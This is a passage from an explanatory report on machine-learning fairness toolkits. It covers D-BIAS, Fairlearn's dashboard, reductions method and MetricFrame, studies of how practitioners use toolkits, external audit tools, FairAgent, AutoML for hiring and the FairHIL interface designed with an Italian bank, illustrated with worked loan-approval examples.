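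Ghai and Mueller also concede that a biased user can make the data worse. They doubled the strength of two arrows, which reduced the share of women with a high income to 1% and raised the share of men with one to 38%. They recommend choosing users responsibly and checking the log of their edits. A log would expose such blatant manipulation, but it helps less when reasonable people disagree about an edit. In the COMPAS data, Ghai and Mueller deleted the arrow from race to prior offences as socially undesirable. Whether this removed a bias or erased relevant information depends on how far such records reflect policing, which is disputed.

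*FairPlay* (2025) adapts D-BIAS for several people, who negotiate over a shared graph. Users typically reached agreement after about five rounds. Negotiation makes one person's prejudice more likely to be challenged, and it suits deciding which influences are fair. It is less suited to establishing which influences exist, since the participants may all share a mistaken belief.

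## Fairlearn: from a dashboard to a code library

Narrowing a gap between groups can reduce accuracy, as it did in D-BIAS, and someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Microsoft's free Python library Fairlearn once had a dashboard that helped users make that decision by comparing many models on one plot. The library is still in active development but no longer includes the dashboard.

Fairlearn started in May 2018 (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, *Fairlearn*, 2023) and at first contained only the code for a research paper on training fairer models. When some of the researchers took the code to companies, they found that few practitioners were ready to correct a yes-or-no classifier and that many first needed to find out whether they had a problem, according to Microsoft's white paper *Fairlearn* (2020). Measuring unfairness then became a main purpose of the library.

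### The dashboard

A data scientist opened the dashboard from a notebook with a short piece of code that supplied the true outcomes, each model's predictions and the protected attributes, which Fairlearn calls sensitive features. Fairlearn's *Assessment* guide explains that the user then chose a protected attribute, such as sex, and a performance metric, such as accuracy.

The results appeared in two panels. "Disparity in performance" showed the metric for each group, the difference between groups, and each group's errors split into overpredictions (false positives) and underpredictions (false negatives). "Disparity in predictions" showed the share of each group that the model selected.

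For the bank in the earlier examples, a user who chose accuracy would see a disparity of zero, but the error breakdown and approval rates would still show the gaps between men and women. The extra charts therefore gave some protection against a badly chosen metric, as long as the user looked beyond the disparity figure.

If the data scientist supplied several models, the dashboard drew each one as a dot, with performance on one axis and disparity on the other. Clicking a dot opened the two panels for that model. *Fairlearn* (Lazzeri, 2020) lists the algorithms that could produce these models. ThresholdOptimizer sets a separate threshold for each group, as some of the What-If Tool's buttons do. GridSearch and ExponentiatedGradient use the *reductions* method from the original research paper.

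### How reductions work

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, start from a constrained problem:

minimise error(h) subject to Mμ(h) ≤ c

Here h is the model and μ(h) lists rates such as each group's approval rate. M specifies which rates to compare, and c how far apart they may be. The method puts a price λ on breaking each constraint and adds it to the error:

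L(h, λ) = error(h) + λᵀ(Mμ(h) − c)

For a bank that wants similar approval rates for men and women, this amounts to

L = error rate + λ × (men's approval rate − women's approval rate − permitted gap)

The bank can divide this penalty among individual applicants. With 100 men and 100 women, one wrong decision raises the error rate by 1/200, while approving one more woman narrows the gap by 1/100. Approving a woman therefore lowers the penalty by the equivalent of 2λ errors, and approving a man raises it by the same amount. Each person's training weight is the difference between the total penalties for refusing and approving them.

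Suppose λ is 0.15, so the credit or charge is 0.3. Refusing a creditworthy woman costs 1 and approving her costs −0.3, which gives her a weight of 1.3. Suppose also that a simple model makes the same decisions as the bank's, and that it refuses 20 people with career breaks whom it can't tell apart:

| Applicants with career breaks | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy women | 7 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
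| Other women | 8 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Creditworthy men | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Other men | 3 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

Without weights, the model refuses all 20 applicants, because nine are creditworthy and 11 are not. With weights, the creditworthy applicants have a total weight of 10.5 and the others 9.5, so the retrained model approves all 20. The approval rates rise from 60% to 65% for men and from 42% to 57% for women. The gap shrinks from 18 to eight percentage points, but the model makes two more errors.

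ExponentiatedGradient repeats this process. It measures the remaining gap, raises λ if the gap is too wide or lowers it if the gap is narrower than required, and trains again. Microsoft says this usually takes 10 to 20 rounds. GridSearch instead trains one model for each of a range of λ values, so the user can compare the resulting compromises on the plot.

The model doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input when it makes a decision. In the example, men with career breaks benefit too, and women without them gain nothing. Unlike reweighing, which sets its weights once, before training, reductions adjust the weights in response to what the trained model does. Agarwal and colleagues found that models trained on data corrected in advance could still be substantially unfair.

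The method has several drawbacks:

- ExponentiatedGradient produces a mixture of models and picks one at random for each decision. If half the mixture approved people with career breaks, two applicants with identical records could receive different answers by chance.
- A high price changes the labels as well as the weights, as Fairlearn's documentation notes. If λ were 0.6 in the example, approving a woman who is not creditworthy would cost less than refusing her, so training would treat her as creditworthy.
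- The method cannot enforce predictive parity, the basis of Northpointe's defence of COMPAS. That metric concerns only the people whom the model selects, and they change with each new model.
- *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, warns that the gap between two groups can be twice the limit the user sets. The limit applies to each group's distance from the overall rate, so a limit of five points allows one group to be five above and the other five below.

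### The lending case

In *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (2020), Dudík, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft and the consulting firm EY tested these methods on more than 300,000 loan applications. They trained a model on 70% of the applications to predict who would default, and tested it on the rest. Each application had 121 features, including sex, which they left out of the model's inputs. About 8% of applicants had defaulted.

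They assumed that lending to someone who defaults costs the bank 11.5 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. With that ratio, the bank's cost is proportional to the average of the two error rates, which they called the weighted error rate.

| | Initial model | Separate thresholds | GridSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who would have repaid, refused | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Men who would have repaid, refused | 35% | 31% | 33% |
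| Women who defaulted, approved | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| Men who defaulted, approved | 31% | 35% | 33% |
| Larger of the two gaps | 8 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Weighted error rate | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The gap nearly disappeared at no measurable cost to the bank. Applying a single new threshold to everyone would have worked much worse, since narrowing the gap to four points that way raised the weighted error rate to 0.40.

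GridSearch, however, narrowed the gap between the groups mainly by refusing more women who would have repaid, while men gained only slightly. Across about 90,000 applications in the test data, rounded figures suggest that the new model refused roughly 1,700 more people who would have repaid and approved about 140 fewer who defaulted. At a ratio of 11.5 to 1, those changes cancel out for the bank, but they may not for applicants. Dudík and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller analysis would weigh the harm of each error to each group.

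Dudík and colleagues plotted several GridSearch models with small gaps. They reported the one with the smallest gap and named two more as candidates for use. A bank that chooses a model this way should measure the gap again on fresh data, because the best of many results is probably partly due to luck.

Dudík and colleagues note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out the separate thresholds, because the lender would have to use each applicant's sex to apply them. GridSearch uses sex only during training, not when the decision is made, but legal scholars disagree about whether that is allowed. The model also relied on features related to age and marital status, which would need their own legal review.

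### MetricFrame replaces the dashboard

In 2021 Microsoft gave up control of Fairlearn, which became an independently governed community project. The dashboard moved to Microsoft's own package, raiwidgets, and Fairlearn's developers later removed it from the library, according to a changelog on Safety CLI.

The library's main tool for audits is now MetricFrame, which calculates any metric separately for each group. The user writes code that supplies a metric, the true outcomes, the predictions and one or more protected attributes. An example in Fairlearn's guide calculates the true positive rate for 16 invented people, divided by two attributes. The guide's output contains only the rates. The counts in this table come from its data:

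| First attribute | Second attribute | People | Truly positive | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 8 | 0 | 0 | NaN |
| b | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| b | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| c | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| d | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

NaN stands for "not a number" and means that nobody belongs to that subgroup. The last row is more misleading. Neither of its two people is truly positive, so the true positive rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Yet the output is 0, the same as for a subgroup in which the model missed every truly positive person. An auditor who sorted the results from worst to best would put this subgroup near the top.

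Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* guide now strongly recommends displaying the number of people in each subgroup. These counts would show which subgroups are empty or tiny, but an auditor would also need the number of true positives and false negatives to identify the meaningless zero.

MetricFrame can also compare groups within categories such as income bands, since a lender would expect to approve richer applicants more often. Fairlearn advises caution because past discrimination may have affected incomes, in which case comparing groups within income bands would hide part of its effect.

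Another function, `plot_model_comparison`, draws the plot of performance against fairness. The user gets the picture but not the dashboard's clickable dots.

### What the software cannot settle

Fairlearn's developers call fairness *sociotechnical*, meaning that it depends on people and institutions as well as software. Microsoft's white paper had already said that nobody can fully "debias" a system or guarantee its fairness. Weerts and colleagues add that the right response to an audit may be to argue against using the system.

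The library focuses on two kinds of harm. *Allocation harms* occur when a system withholds something like a loan or a job, and *quality-of-service harms* occur when it works less well for some people than for others. The library does not measure whether a system demeans people or reinforces stereotypes.

The developers apply this position by combining instructions for the code with lessons on social context. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* guide introduces *construct validity*, meaning whether the data measure what they are supposed to measure. The *Frequently asked questions* page gives the example of a company that screens job applicants by predicting their future performance reviews. If biased managers have given women worse reviews, a model can predict those reviews accurately and still misjudge women's potential, and no metric calculated from the reviews would reveal the problem.

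Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions* notebook recreates the EY case as an exercise. Before calculating any metrics, students identify who might be harmed and how. A wrongly refused applicant may be unable to buy a home or start a business, while one who receives a loan and defaults may suffer a large drop in credit score. The students then choose metrics that match these harms.

EY's data are private, so the notebook uses records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan and adds an artificial feature to create a disparity. In the notebook, women fare worse on both kinds of error, whereas in EY's data, men who would have repaid were refused more often. The notebook shows a sensible order of work, but its figures are not evidence about real lending.

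These lessons help only the people who read them. MetricFrame returns a result whether or not the user has thought about harms, and a loan officer is unlikely to find lessons placed among instructions for Python programmers.

### What non-programmers lost

A loan officer could not use the original dashboard alone, because someone had to train the models and open the notebook. But once it was open, a manager could switch from sex to age, choose another metric or click on a different model without writing code. With MetricFrame, a manager who doesn't code has to ask a data scientist to make each of these changes. Neither of the 2020 white papers reports a test with users, so it is unclear how often non-programmers used the dashboard or whether they understood it.

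Data scientists gained more than they lost when Fairlearn moved from a dashboard to a code library. With the library, they can use their own metrics, combine several protected attributes and rerun the same audit automatically whenever a model changes.

Microsoft meanwhile aimed its own version at a wider audience. Its *Public preview* (2021) announced a fairness dashboard in Azure Machine Learning, the company's cloud service, for data scientists, model evaluators and business executives. Microsoft's *Public preview* (2022) introduced the successor, the Responsible AI dashboard, which combines fairness metrics, calculated with Fairlearn, with tools for finding errors, explaining predictions and editing individual records. The dashboard's documentation lists product managers and risk officers among the intended users. They can also receive a PDF scorecard, which they can open without technical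 skill but can't use to ask new questions.

The dashboard has technical limits that matter for fairness audits. In Azure, Microsoft supports only models built with scikit-learn or wrapped to behave like them, and tells users to reduce their data to 5,000 records or fewer. In the EY case, cutting the test data to that size would widen the margin of error for the gap in false negative rates from about two percentage points to about nine. The initial model's six-point gap could then be mistaken for chance. Users also need a separate tool, such as Fairlearn, to mitigate any unfairness they find.

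### Status in 2026

Fairlearn released version 0.14.0 in June 2026, and by then its website already had documentation for a development version of 0.15.0. The release notes, Fairlearn's *v0.14.0*, mostly list maintenance work, such as support for a newer version of Python. Fairlearn's FAQ also lists a February 2026 release of Aequitas, version 1.1.0, which PyPI's page did not yet show in May.

Microsoft's dashboard is still available but shows little sign of development. Good First Issue's *microsoft/responsible-ai-toolbox* page, updated in December 2025, lists the last code change as February 2025, and Snyk, which monitors software packages, rates the maintenance of raiwidgets as "Inactive". According to depscope's *raiwidgets*, the package was still at version 0.36.0 in spring 2026 and had about 1,700 downloads a week. Pluralsight's *Assess Fairness and Mitigate Bias*, a training exercise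 updated in April 2026, still has students build the dashboard to compare a credit model's predictions across age groups.

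## How data scientists use fairness toolkits at work

Many of the tests described so far used students or asked people how much they liked a tool. Other researchers have studied machine-learning professionals, the intended users of libraries such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn.

Lee and Jatinder Singh (2021), in *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, compared six toolkits and questioned practitioners in a focus group, interviews and a survey to assess whether such toolkits are fit for commercial use. Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Fairness in Practice*, had 20 practitioners use fairness toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario, and developed a rubric for evaluating toolkits. Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, had 11 practitioners think aloud as they worked with a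 toolkit, then ran a survey in which each question received between 21 and 56 answers.

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these observational studies. The researchers gave 30 practitioners a hospital's records and asked them to investigate whether a model could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Twenty already knew Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and the other ten had no practical experience with fairness metrics. After the hospital task, those ten had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task, predicting who would make heavy use of medical services. Participants mostly described what they would do, and the researchers supplied prepared code to save time.

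### Choosing a metric

Twelve of the 30 participants ran every metric the toolkit offered without considering what each one meant. They accepted the model if certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values.

Aequitas's fairness tree implies that the choice of metric depends on how a model's predictions are used. False negatives matter most when a hospital offers follow-up care to patients the model predicts will return, while false positives matter most when an insurer charges more to patients the model predicts will be expensive. Because the metrics conflict, someone who calculates all of them will often find one that looks acceptable.

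Practitioners with more experience of fairness work were less likely to accept the toolkit uncritically:

| Experience with fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Some | 9 | 4 |
| Extensive | 11 | 2 |

The groups are so small that the pattern is only suggestive. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first and last rows would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

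How people had learned about fairness may matter more. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or in interdisciplinary teams judged metrics by the use case. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without considering what it meant. Balayn and colleagues caution that interviews can't establish causes. People who seek out such discussions may have been more critical to begin with.

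Deng and colleagues also observed practitioners copying example code. This is a normal way to learn a library, but the copied code keeps the example's metric and groups, which may not suit the new problem. Lee and Singh's participants wanted more help choosing them. Thirunahari's slides on Lee and Singh's study, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, list a steep learning curve and limited guidance on metrics among the gaps the study found. More written guidance may not be enough, since Balayn and colleagues found that practitioners did not always heed the warnings already in Fairlearn.

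### Fitting the toolkit to the task

Much of the toolkits' code assumes a yes-or-no decision, but many models predict a quantity. One participant in Deng and colleagues' study recast such a problem as classification to be able to use the toolkit.

Sorting numerical predictions into favourable and unfavourable outcomes can hide the unfairness an audit is looking for. Suppose a lender's model predicts how much each applicant can afford to borrow, and its predictions are accurate for men but €2,000 too low for women. A data scientist counts any prediction above €10,000 as favourable. If nearly everyone is well above or well below that line, the error changes almost nobody's classification and the audit finds no gap, even though a woman who could afford to borrow €20,000 is offered only €18,000.

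The conversion is often unnecessary for measurement, because Fairlearn's MetricFrame can calculate any metric for each group, including the average error in euros. Part of the practitioner's difficulty was therefore finding the right function, which better examples could solve. Mitigation is harder to adapt, because many mitigation algorithms work by changing yes-or-no labels or decisions.

Lee and Singh's participants had similar trouble adapting toolkits to their own use cases and connecting them to existing code. *Interactive Human-Centric Bias Mitigation* (Vejsbjerg, Daly and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the features data scientists in that study valued most was the "ability to adapt to a context-specific use case and data".

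### When the protected attribute is missing

A practitioner in Deng and colleagues' study worked with Swedish data that did not record race, so no toolkit could compare racial groups. Another practitioner deleted the column for sex. Leaving sex out of a model's inputs may be sensible or legally necessary, but deleting it from the data makes it impossible to check whether the model treats men and women differently. The model can still disadvantage women through features correlated with sex. One of Balayn and colleagues' participants realised this only when the interviewer brought up such features.

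An auditor could try to infer the missing attribute, for instance from first names, but errors in the guesses make the gap look smaller. In the earlier loan example, the bank approved 42% of women and 60% of men. Suppose an auditor guesses each applicant's sex correctly 80% of the time, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the bank's decisions. The apparent approval rates are then

women: 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 60% = 45.6%

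men: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 42% = 56.4%

The disparate impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, and the bank passes the four-fifths test without changing any decisions. An auditor who knows how often the guesses are wrong can correct for this, but the toolkits' standard metrics do not.

### Explaining results to colleagues who do not code

Data scientists rarely decide alone whether a company will use a model. Balayn and colleagues' participants often said they could point out harms, but that whoever had requested the model had the final say. Those decision-makers need to understand the audit, and Lee and Singh found that the toolkits' results needed "translation" for them. Practitioners complained about both too much information and oversimplified presentation of complex results.

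One experienced user in Balayn and colleagues' study valued toolkits because they made fairness accessible to business colleagues who couldn't code. A practitioner in Deng and colleagues' study discussed a dashboard for this purpose. Fairlearn used to have a dashboard but removed it, so its users now have to make suitable charts themselves.

A clear explanation can also make a technical fix unacceptable. One of Balayn's participants thought a company could not publicly admit to flipping some of a model's decisions in post-processing, because people would see this as deliberately adding bias.

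Vejsbjerg and colleagues, at IBM, built a demonstration that makes such effects visible. It runs several mitigation algorithms on the user's data and divides people into four groups:

- people whose decision no algorithm changes
- people whom every algorithm moves to the favourable decision
- people whom every algorithm moves to the unfavourable decision
- people on whom the algorithms disagree.

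The user says what should happen to sample cases from the last group, and the system recommends the algorithm that best matches these answers. The user can therefore choose between algorithms by judging cases, which a loan officer could do. For the other groups, the system shows a computer-generated portrait of a "typical" member, based on the group's most common attributes. As with FairVis's clusters, many members may not fit that description, and a face could also evoke stereotypes. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report no test with users.

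### Where the toolkits helped

The best evidence in the toolkits' favour comes from the ten newcomers in Balayn and colleagues' study. In the hospital task, they did not think of fairness on their own. After the tutorial, they discussed how their model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against one another and against accuracy, and considered ways to mitigate the problems. One said the toolkit had made them realise that bias does not come only from the dataset. Another expected to run a quick check in future if the software made it easy.

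The improvement may not be entirely due to the software. The newcomers also had a tutorial and a long conversation about fairness, and several credited the conversation more than the toolkit. A comparison group that had the conversation but no toolkit would have separated their effects. The newcomers' progress was also limited, since six of the ten took the toolkit at face value.

Experienced users mainly said toolkits saved them time. Over half of the more experienced practitioners also worried that toolkits could mislead people or narrow their thinking. The researchers found no sign that using a toolkit made people think more or less about concerns that no metric captures, such as whether a hospital should use such a model at all.

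These findings partly support the charge of box-ticking. A toolkit gets people to look for unfairness when they otherwise would not, but many of them stop once they have a number. Experience with machine learning can matter too. Three practitioners with long experience but no fairness training compared the model's performance across subgroups without being told to, while some less experienced people with fairness training did not.

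### Why practitioners adopt a toolkit

The observational studies put much of the blame on difficult software. A survey of 181 software practitioners by Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, points elsewhere. They asked how useful and easy respondents expected fairness toolkits to be, whether their employer supported them, and how often they used one. A statistical model then estimated how strongly each answer predicted the intention to use a toolkit:

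| Predictor of intention to use a toolkit | Standardised effect | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness | 0.47 | Yes |
| Habit | 0.32 | Yes |
| Organisational support | 0.09 | No |
| Expected ease of use | 0.06 | No |

An effect of 0.47 means that respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on expected usefulness scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on intention, if their other answers were the same. Habit was also the best predictor of actual use, with an effect of 0.54. That result is nearly circular, because people who often use a tool will say that using it has become a habit.

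The survey does not rule out a modest benefit from ease of use, since the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from about −0.12 to 0.23. Voria and colleagues also gave priority to people who already knew fairness toolkits, so the sample was less likely to include anyone who had given up at the first installation error.

Their finding on organisational support is harder to reconcile with Balayn and colleagues' interviews, where participants named lack of time, incentives and clear responsibility as obstacles. Both findings could hold if support affects how thoroughly people audit a model more than whether they use a toolkit at all, but neither study tested this.

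None of this research followed a real model into use to see whether people received fairer decisions. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) call for evaluations of whether such tools change how people develop AI and the outcomes that follow. Those evaluations would require access to companies' models before and after an audit, which few companies grant.

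### Which projects survive

A company that builds an audit into its routine needs the toolkit to keep working when Python or another library changes. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, examined fairness projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code. They trained a classifier on 1,003 other projects whose status earlier researchers had labelled, and used it to sort the fairness projects:

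| Status | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Active (at least one change in the past six months) | 32.2% |
| Inactive (unmaintained, with little recent activity) | 62.7% |
| Archived (the owner has made the code read-only) | 5.1% |

They also report that 53% of projects became inactive within their first three years. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives the number of projects variously as 50, 61 and 62, while the percentages in the table match 19, 37 and 3 out of 59. The researchers kept only the top ten search results for each keyword, which favours well-known projects, and obscure ones probably become inactive more often.

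Active projects had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones, a statistically significant difference. Owners of inactive projects had made more of the changes themselves, though this difference narrowly missed significance. A project that depends on one doctoral student is likely to stop when the student graduates.

Mim and colleagues found that projects from industry and other non-academic organisations were the most stable, but corporate backing doesn't guarantee that a toolkit will be maintained. Developers merged 637 sets of code changes into Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox in 2022, but the project has had little activity since, and Google has abandoned the What-If Tool. The number of recent contributors is probably a better guide for data scientists choosing a toolkit than who first owned it.

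### What outside auditors lack

The practitioners described so far could usually obtain their own employer's data. A journalist or campaigner who wants to audit someone else's model often cannot. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 people who build or use them, from technology companies, government, universities, newsrooms and civil society groups. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit at which people would use them:

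| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting standards, for example with principles or checklists | 184 |
| Analysing performance, including fairness | 116 |
| Discovering harms and systems to audit | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Campaigning for change after an audit | 13 |
| Getting access to data or models through the developer | 12 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |

These counts are approximate, and a summary elsewhere in the paper gives slightly higher ones for most stages. They add up to more than 390, so some tools evidently serve more than one stage. Nearly three-quarters of the entries are for setting standards or analysing performance, and the differences between the two sets of counts are too small to remove that imbalance.

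To use Aequitas on a bank's lending model, an outside auditor needs each applicant's decision, protected attributes and true outcome, which usually only the bank has. One civil society auditor told researchers, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data". Most tools that provide access through a developer come from companies, which control what auditors may see. Some also require auditors to explain their purpose in advance, so a company could prepare for the test.

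Auditors can instead collect data from outside the company, for example with software that visits a website under different user profiles. Most such tools are open source, but auditors usually have to adapt them, and they break when the website changes. Some journalists still preferred this approach. One argued that inside access can be a trap because the company limits what an auditor sees, whereas the system's outputs show what it does to people. Collecting data from outside works for a public website but not for a bank's loan decisions, which applicants receive privately.

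Ojewale and colleagues also cite Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey of 152 audit practitioners. Of these, 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two auditors could therefore run the same software on the same model and examine different things.

The interviewees came mostly from the researchers' networks in North America and Europe. The search for tools ended in September 2023, so the catalogue doesn't include newer ones, such as those that use language models.

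### Letting a language model propose the audit

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FairAgent*, address the steep learning curve by having a large language model make most of the technical proposals. The user uploads a dataset to a web page, and the system works through it in stages:

1. It calculates summary statistics, such as how often values are missing in each demographic group.
2. The language model reads these and suggests which column is the outcome and which are protected attributes.
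3. The system prepares the data and trains ordinary models as a baseline, then measures their unfairness.
4. It suggests a fairness metric and a mitigation method, such as reweighing or adversarial debiasing.
5. It trains models with different settings to find the most accurate one that stays within the user's limit on unfairness, and compares it with the baseline.

The user can override the suggested attributes, metric and method. A data scientist who would otherwise copy example code at least gets suggestions based on the actual data.

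Dai and colleagues tested the system with five language models on the US census records and on the records of about 27,000 law students, where the task is to predict who passes the bar exam. They set the limit at 0.05, with a tolerance of 0.01. All 40 combinations of language model, dataset, metric and training method stayed within it. Accuracy was mostly about 84% on the census data and 90% on the law school data, but it fell to 73% in one law school run, which a user who looked only at the fairness figure would have missed.

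The experiment shows that the system can reach a target once someone has set it, but not that the language model sets good targets. Researchers have used both datasets for years, and their protected attributes are well known, so suggesting sex or race required little insight. A harder test would use a company's own data, with cryptic column names and no obvious protected attribute.

Dai and colleagues say the system reduces development time and the need for expertise, but they report no test with users and no measurement of time saved. Many newcomers in Balayn and colleagues' study accepted a toolkit's numbers without question, and novices may find it even harder to question this system's fluent recommendations, which come with an option to accept them. The five language models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models would probably make better suggestions, but users might then be less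 inclined to check them.

### Automated modelling for hiring

Companies sell *automated machine learning* (AutoML) software, which selects and tunes a model for the user, so a human resources manager can build one to screen applicants. In the doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) examined eight AutoML tools for fairness features. Four have graphical interfaces, including DataRobot and Dataiku, and four are code libraries, including AutoGluon and PyCaret.

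Narayanan worked through each interface as a non-expert might, trying to find bias, correct it and produce a report for an audit. He also ran the tools on hiring datasets and calculated group fairness metrics for the resulting models. Only a few tools gave visible alerts or explanations about fairness, and very few had charts comparing metrics across groups. Most did not let users meaningfully adjust fairness settings. They also offered little help spotting stand-ins for protected attributes, such as a postcode that reveals an applicant's ethnicity.

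These omissions matter more in AutoML than in a library for data scientists, because data scientists can add Fairlearn to a project themselves, while a recruiter who depends on the graphical interface can only use what it offers. Employers remain responsible for the result. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

The walkthroughs can show that a feature is missing or hard to find, but not how recruiters would behave if it were there, because Narayanan simulated the users instead of testing with real ones.

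### Warnings at the moment of choice

In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) tested such a feature with non-experts. They built a simple AutoML website and asked participants to use 10,000 US mortgage records to build the best possible model for predicting loan approvals. Participants selected input variables, chose one of three algorithms and trained the model with a click.

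Half the participants saw only the model's accuracy and a related performance score. The others also saw a short caution, which they could ignore, whenever they ticked race, gender or ethnicity. After training, this second group saw a chart of the true positive rate for each group in the data. The researchers recruited 48 people and excluded 14 who failed attention checks or didn't follow the instructions, leaving 17 in each condition.

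| Average result | Performance scores only | With warning and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features in the final model (out of 3) | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| Largest gap in true positive rate | 14.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| Moral acceptability of own model (out of 7) | 3.60 | 3.05 |

The first two differences are statistically significant. If models from the two conditions were paired at random, the model built with the warning and chart would have the smaller gap in about 80% of pairs. This is unusually direct evidence for a fairness interface, because the study measured the models people built and not just their opinions.

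The differences in usability and moral acceptability could be due to chance. Li and Toxtli-Hernández conclude that the additions did not harm usability, but with so few participants, the results are also compatible with a drop of nearly 12 points. They suggest that participants judged their fairer models more harshly because the chart made them aware of the remaining gaps.

The study tested the warning and the chart only together, so a designer can't tell whether one would be enough. It also does not report whether the fairer models were less accurate. The benefit may be smaller in real lending, because participants without the warning typically used two or three of the sensitive features, which a US lender would normally exclude from the start for legal reasons. The remaining risk comes from features that stand in for race or sex, which the warning did not cover.

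## FairHIL: an interface for loan officers and data scientists

Loan officers know things about borrowers that datasets don't record, but they have had little say in the design of fairness tools. Nakao and colleagues worked with an Italian bank to find out what its loan officers and data scientists each needed from such a tool. They then designed FairHIL (HIL stands for "human in the loop"), a prototype for both groups.

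FairHIL's designers began by reviewing five existing interfaces. The What-If Tool, FairVis and FairSight were for people who knew machine learning, and Silva's developers hoped to reach novices as well. Only the Fairness Elicitation Interface was designed for people without technical training, and it was meant to learn what they considered fair, not to support a full audit. All five tools could compare groups, but only Silva had a causal graph, and only the What-If Tool showed the boundary between approval and refusal.

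### Two rounds of workshops

Six loan officers and six data scientists took part. Each group met separately online for two hours in September 2020 and again in November. Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues (2021) describe the team's method in *Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency* and name the bank as Intesa Sanpaolo.

In the first workshop, participants discussed what makes a loan decision fair and then examined 1,000 real, anonymised applications, each with 26 features, including age, nationality, household income and the purpose of the loan. Participants decided how to investigate, and the researchers drew charts on request and showed them a simple causal graph. The researchers then built a mock-up based on what they had learned. In the second workshop, they clicked through it on a shared screen and asked for comments.

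The officers saw a model as an extra source of advice. One, who had worked for two years in a small-town branch, thought personal knowledge of a customer could help the system reach the right decision. The data scientists expected people to check a model before the bank adopted it. Officers would therefore mainly need help with single applications, and data scientists with the model as a whole.

Their ideas of fairness differed in the same way. The officers agreed that young people, foreigners and people without a credit history could be at a disadvantage as groups. But they mostly judged individual cases, and looked most often at affordability, meaning whether an applicant's income covered their outgoings and the loan. One officer asked why a person who could afford a loan should get one answer for a car and another for healthcare. The data scientists preferred group metrics, which they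 could calculate objectively. They avoided individual fairness, and one data scientist asked how anyone could assess whether two people were similar.

The officers' knowledge of lending helped them interpret differences between groups, but it could also lead them to excuse those differences. One officer noticed that the bank rejected foreign applicants more often than Italian citizens. Another called the difference "nothing unusual", since citizens usually earn more. Income may explain the difference, but to test this, the officer would have to compare citizens and foreigners with similar incomes.

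### How far their needs overlapped

Nakao and colleagues turned the discussions into a list of 37 requirements. The loan officers and data scientists both wanted 25 of them, including acceptance rates for each group of applicants, custom metrics and comparisons of similar applications. Ten came only from the data scientists, including the ability to fill in missing values and automatically balance accuracy against fairness. The other two came only from the loan officers, who wanted to change an applicant's details to see whether the result changes, and to tell data scientists which features the model should not use.

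The researchers were surprised at how much the loan officers and data scientists agreed. Of the officers' 27 requirements, 25 were also on the data scientists' list. However, this count weights every requirement equally. For example, both groups are listed as wanting a fairness metric for individual cases, although the data scientists rarely raised individual fairness.

The workshops may also have encouraged agreement, because both groups examined the same records and commented on the same designs. Four of the shared requirements concern a causal graph that the researchers had introduced. Loan officers might not have asked for a causal graph if they had been describing their ideal tool from scratch.

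### Choosing a metric or building one

FairHIL has seven components. The first is part of the setup, where the user loads the data, selects the outcome to study and marks the protected attributes. Data scientists can then choose from five fairness metrics: statistical parity difference, disparate impact ratio, equal opportunity difference, average odds difference and the Theil index.

The *Theil index* comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income. AI Fairness 360 applies it to the benefit b that each person receives from a model:

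T = (1/n) Σᵢ (bᵢ/μ) × ln(bᵢ/μ)

Here μ is the average benefit. A correct decision counts as 1, an undeserved approval as 2, and a wrongful refusal as 0. In the earlier loan example, the model made 176 correct decisions, approved eight people who were not creditworthy and refused 16 who were, which gives an index of about 0.10. Zero would mean that everyone benefited equally. The calculation doesn't include sex, so it can't show which group the errors affected more.

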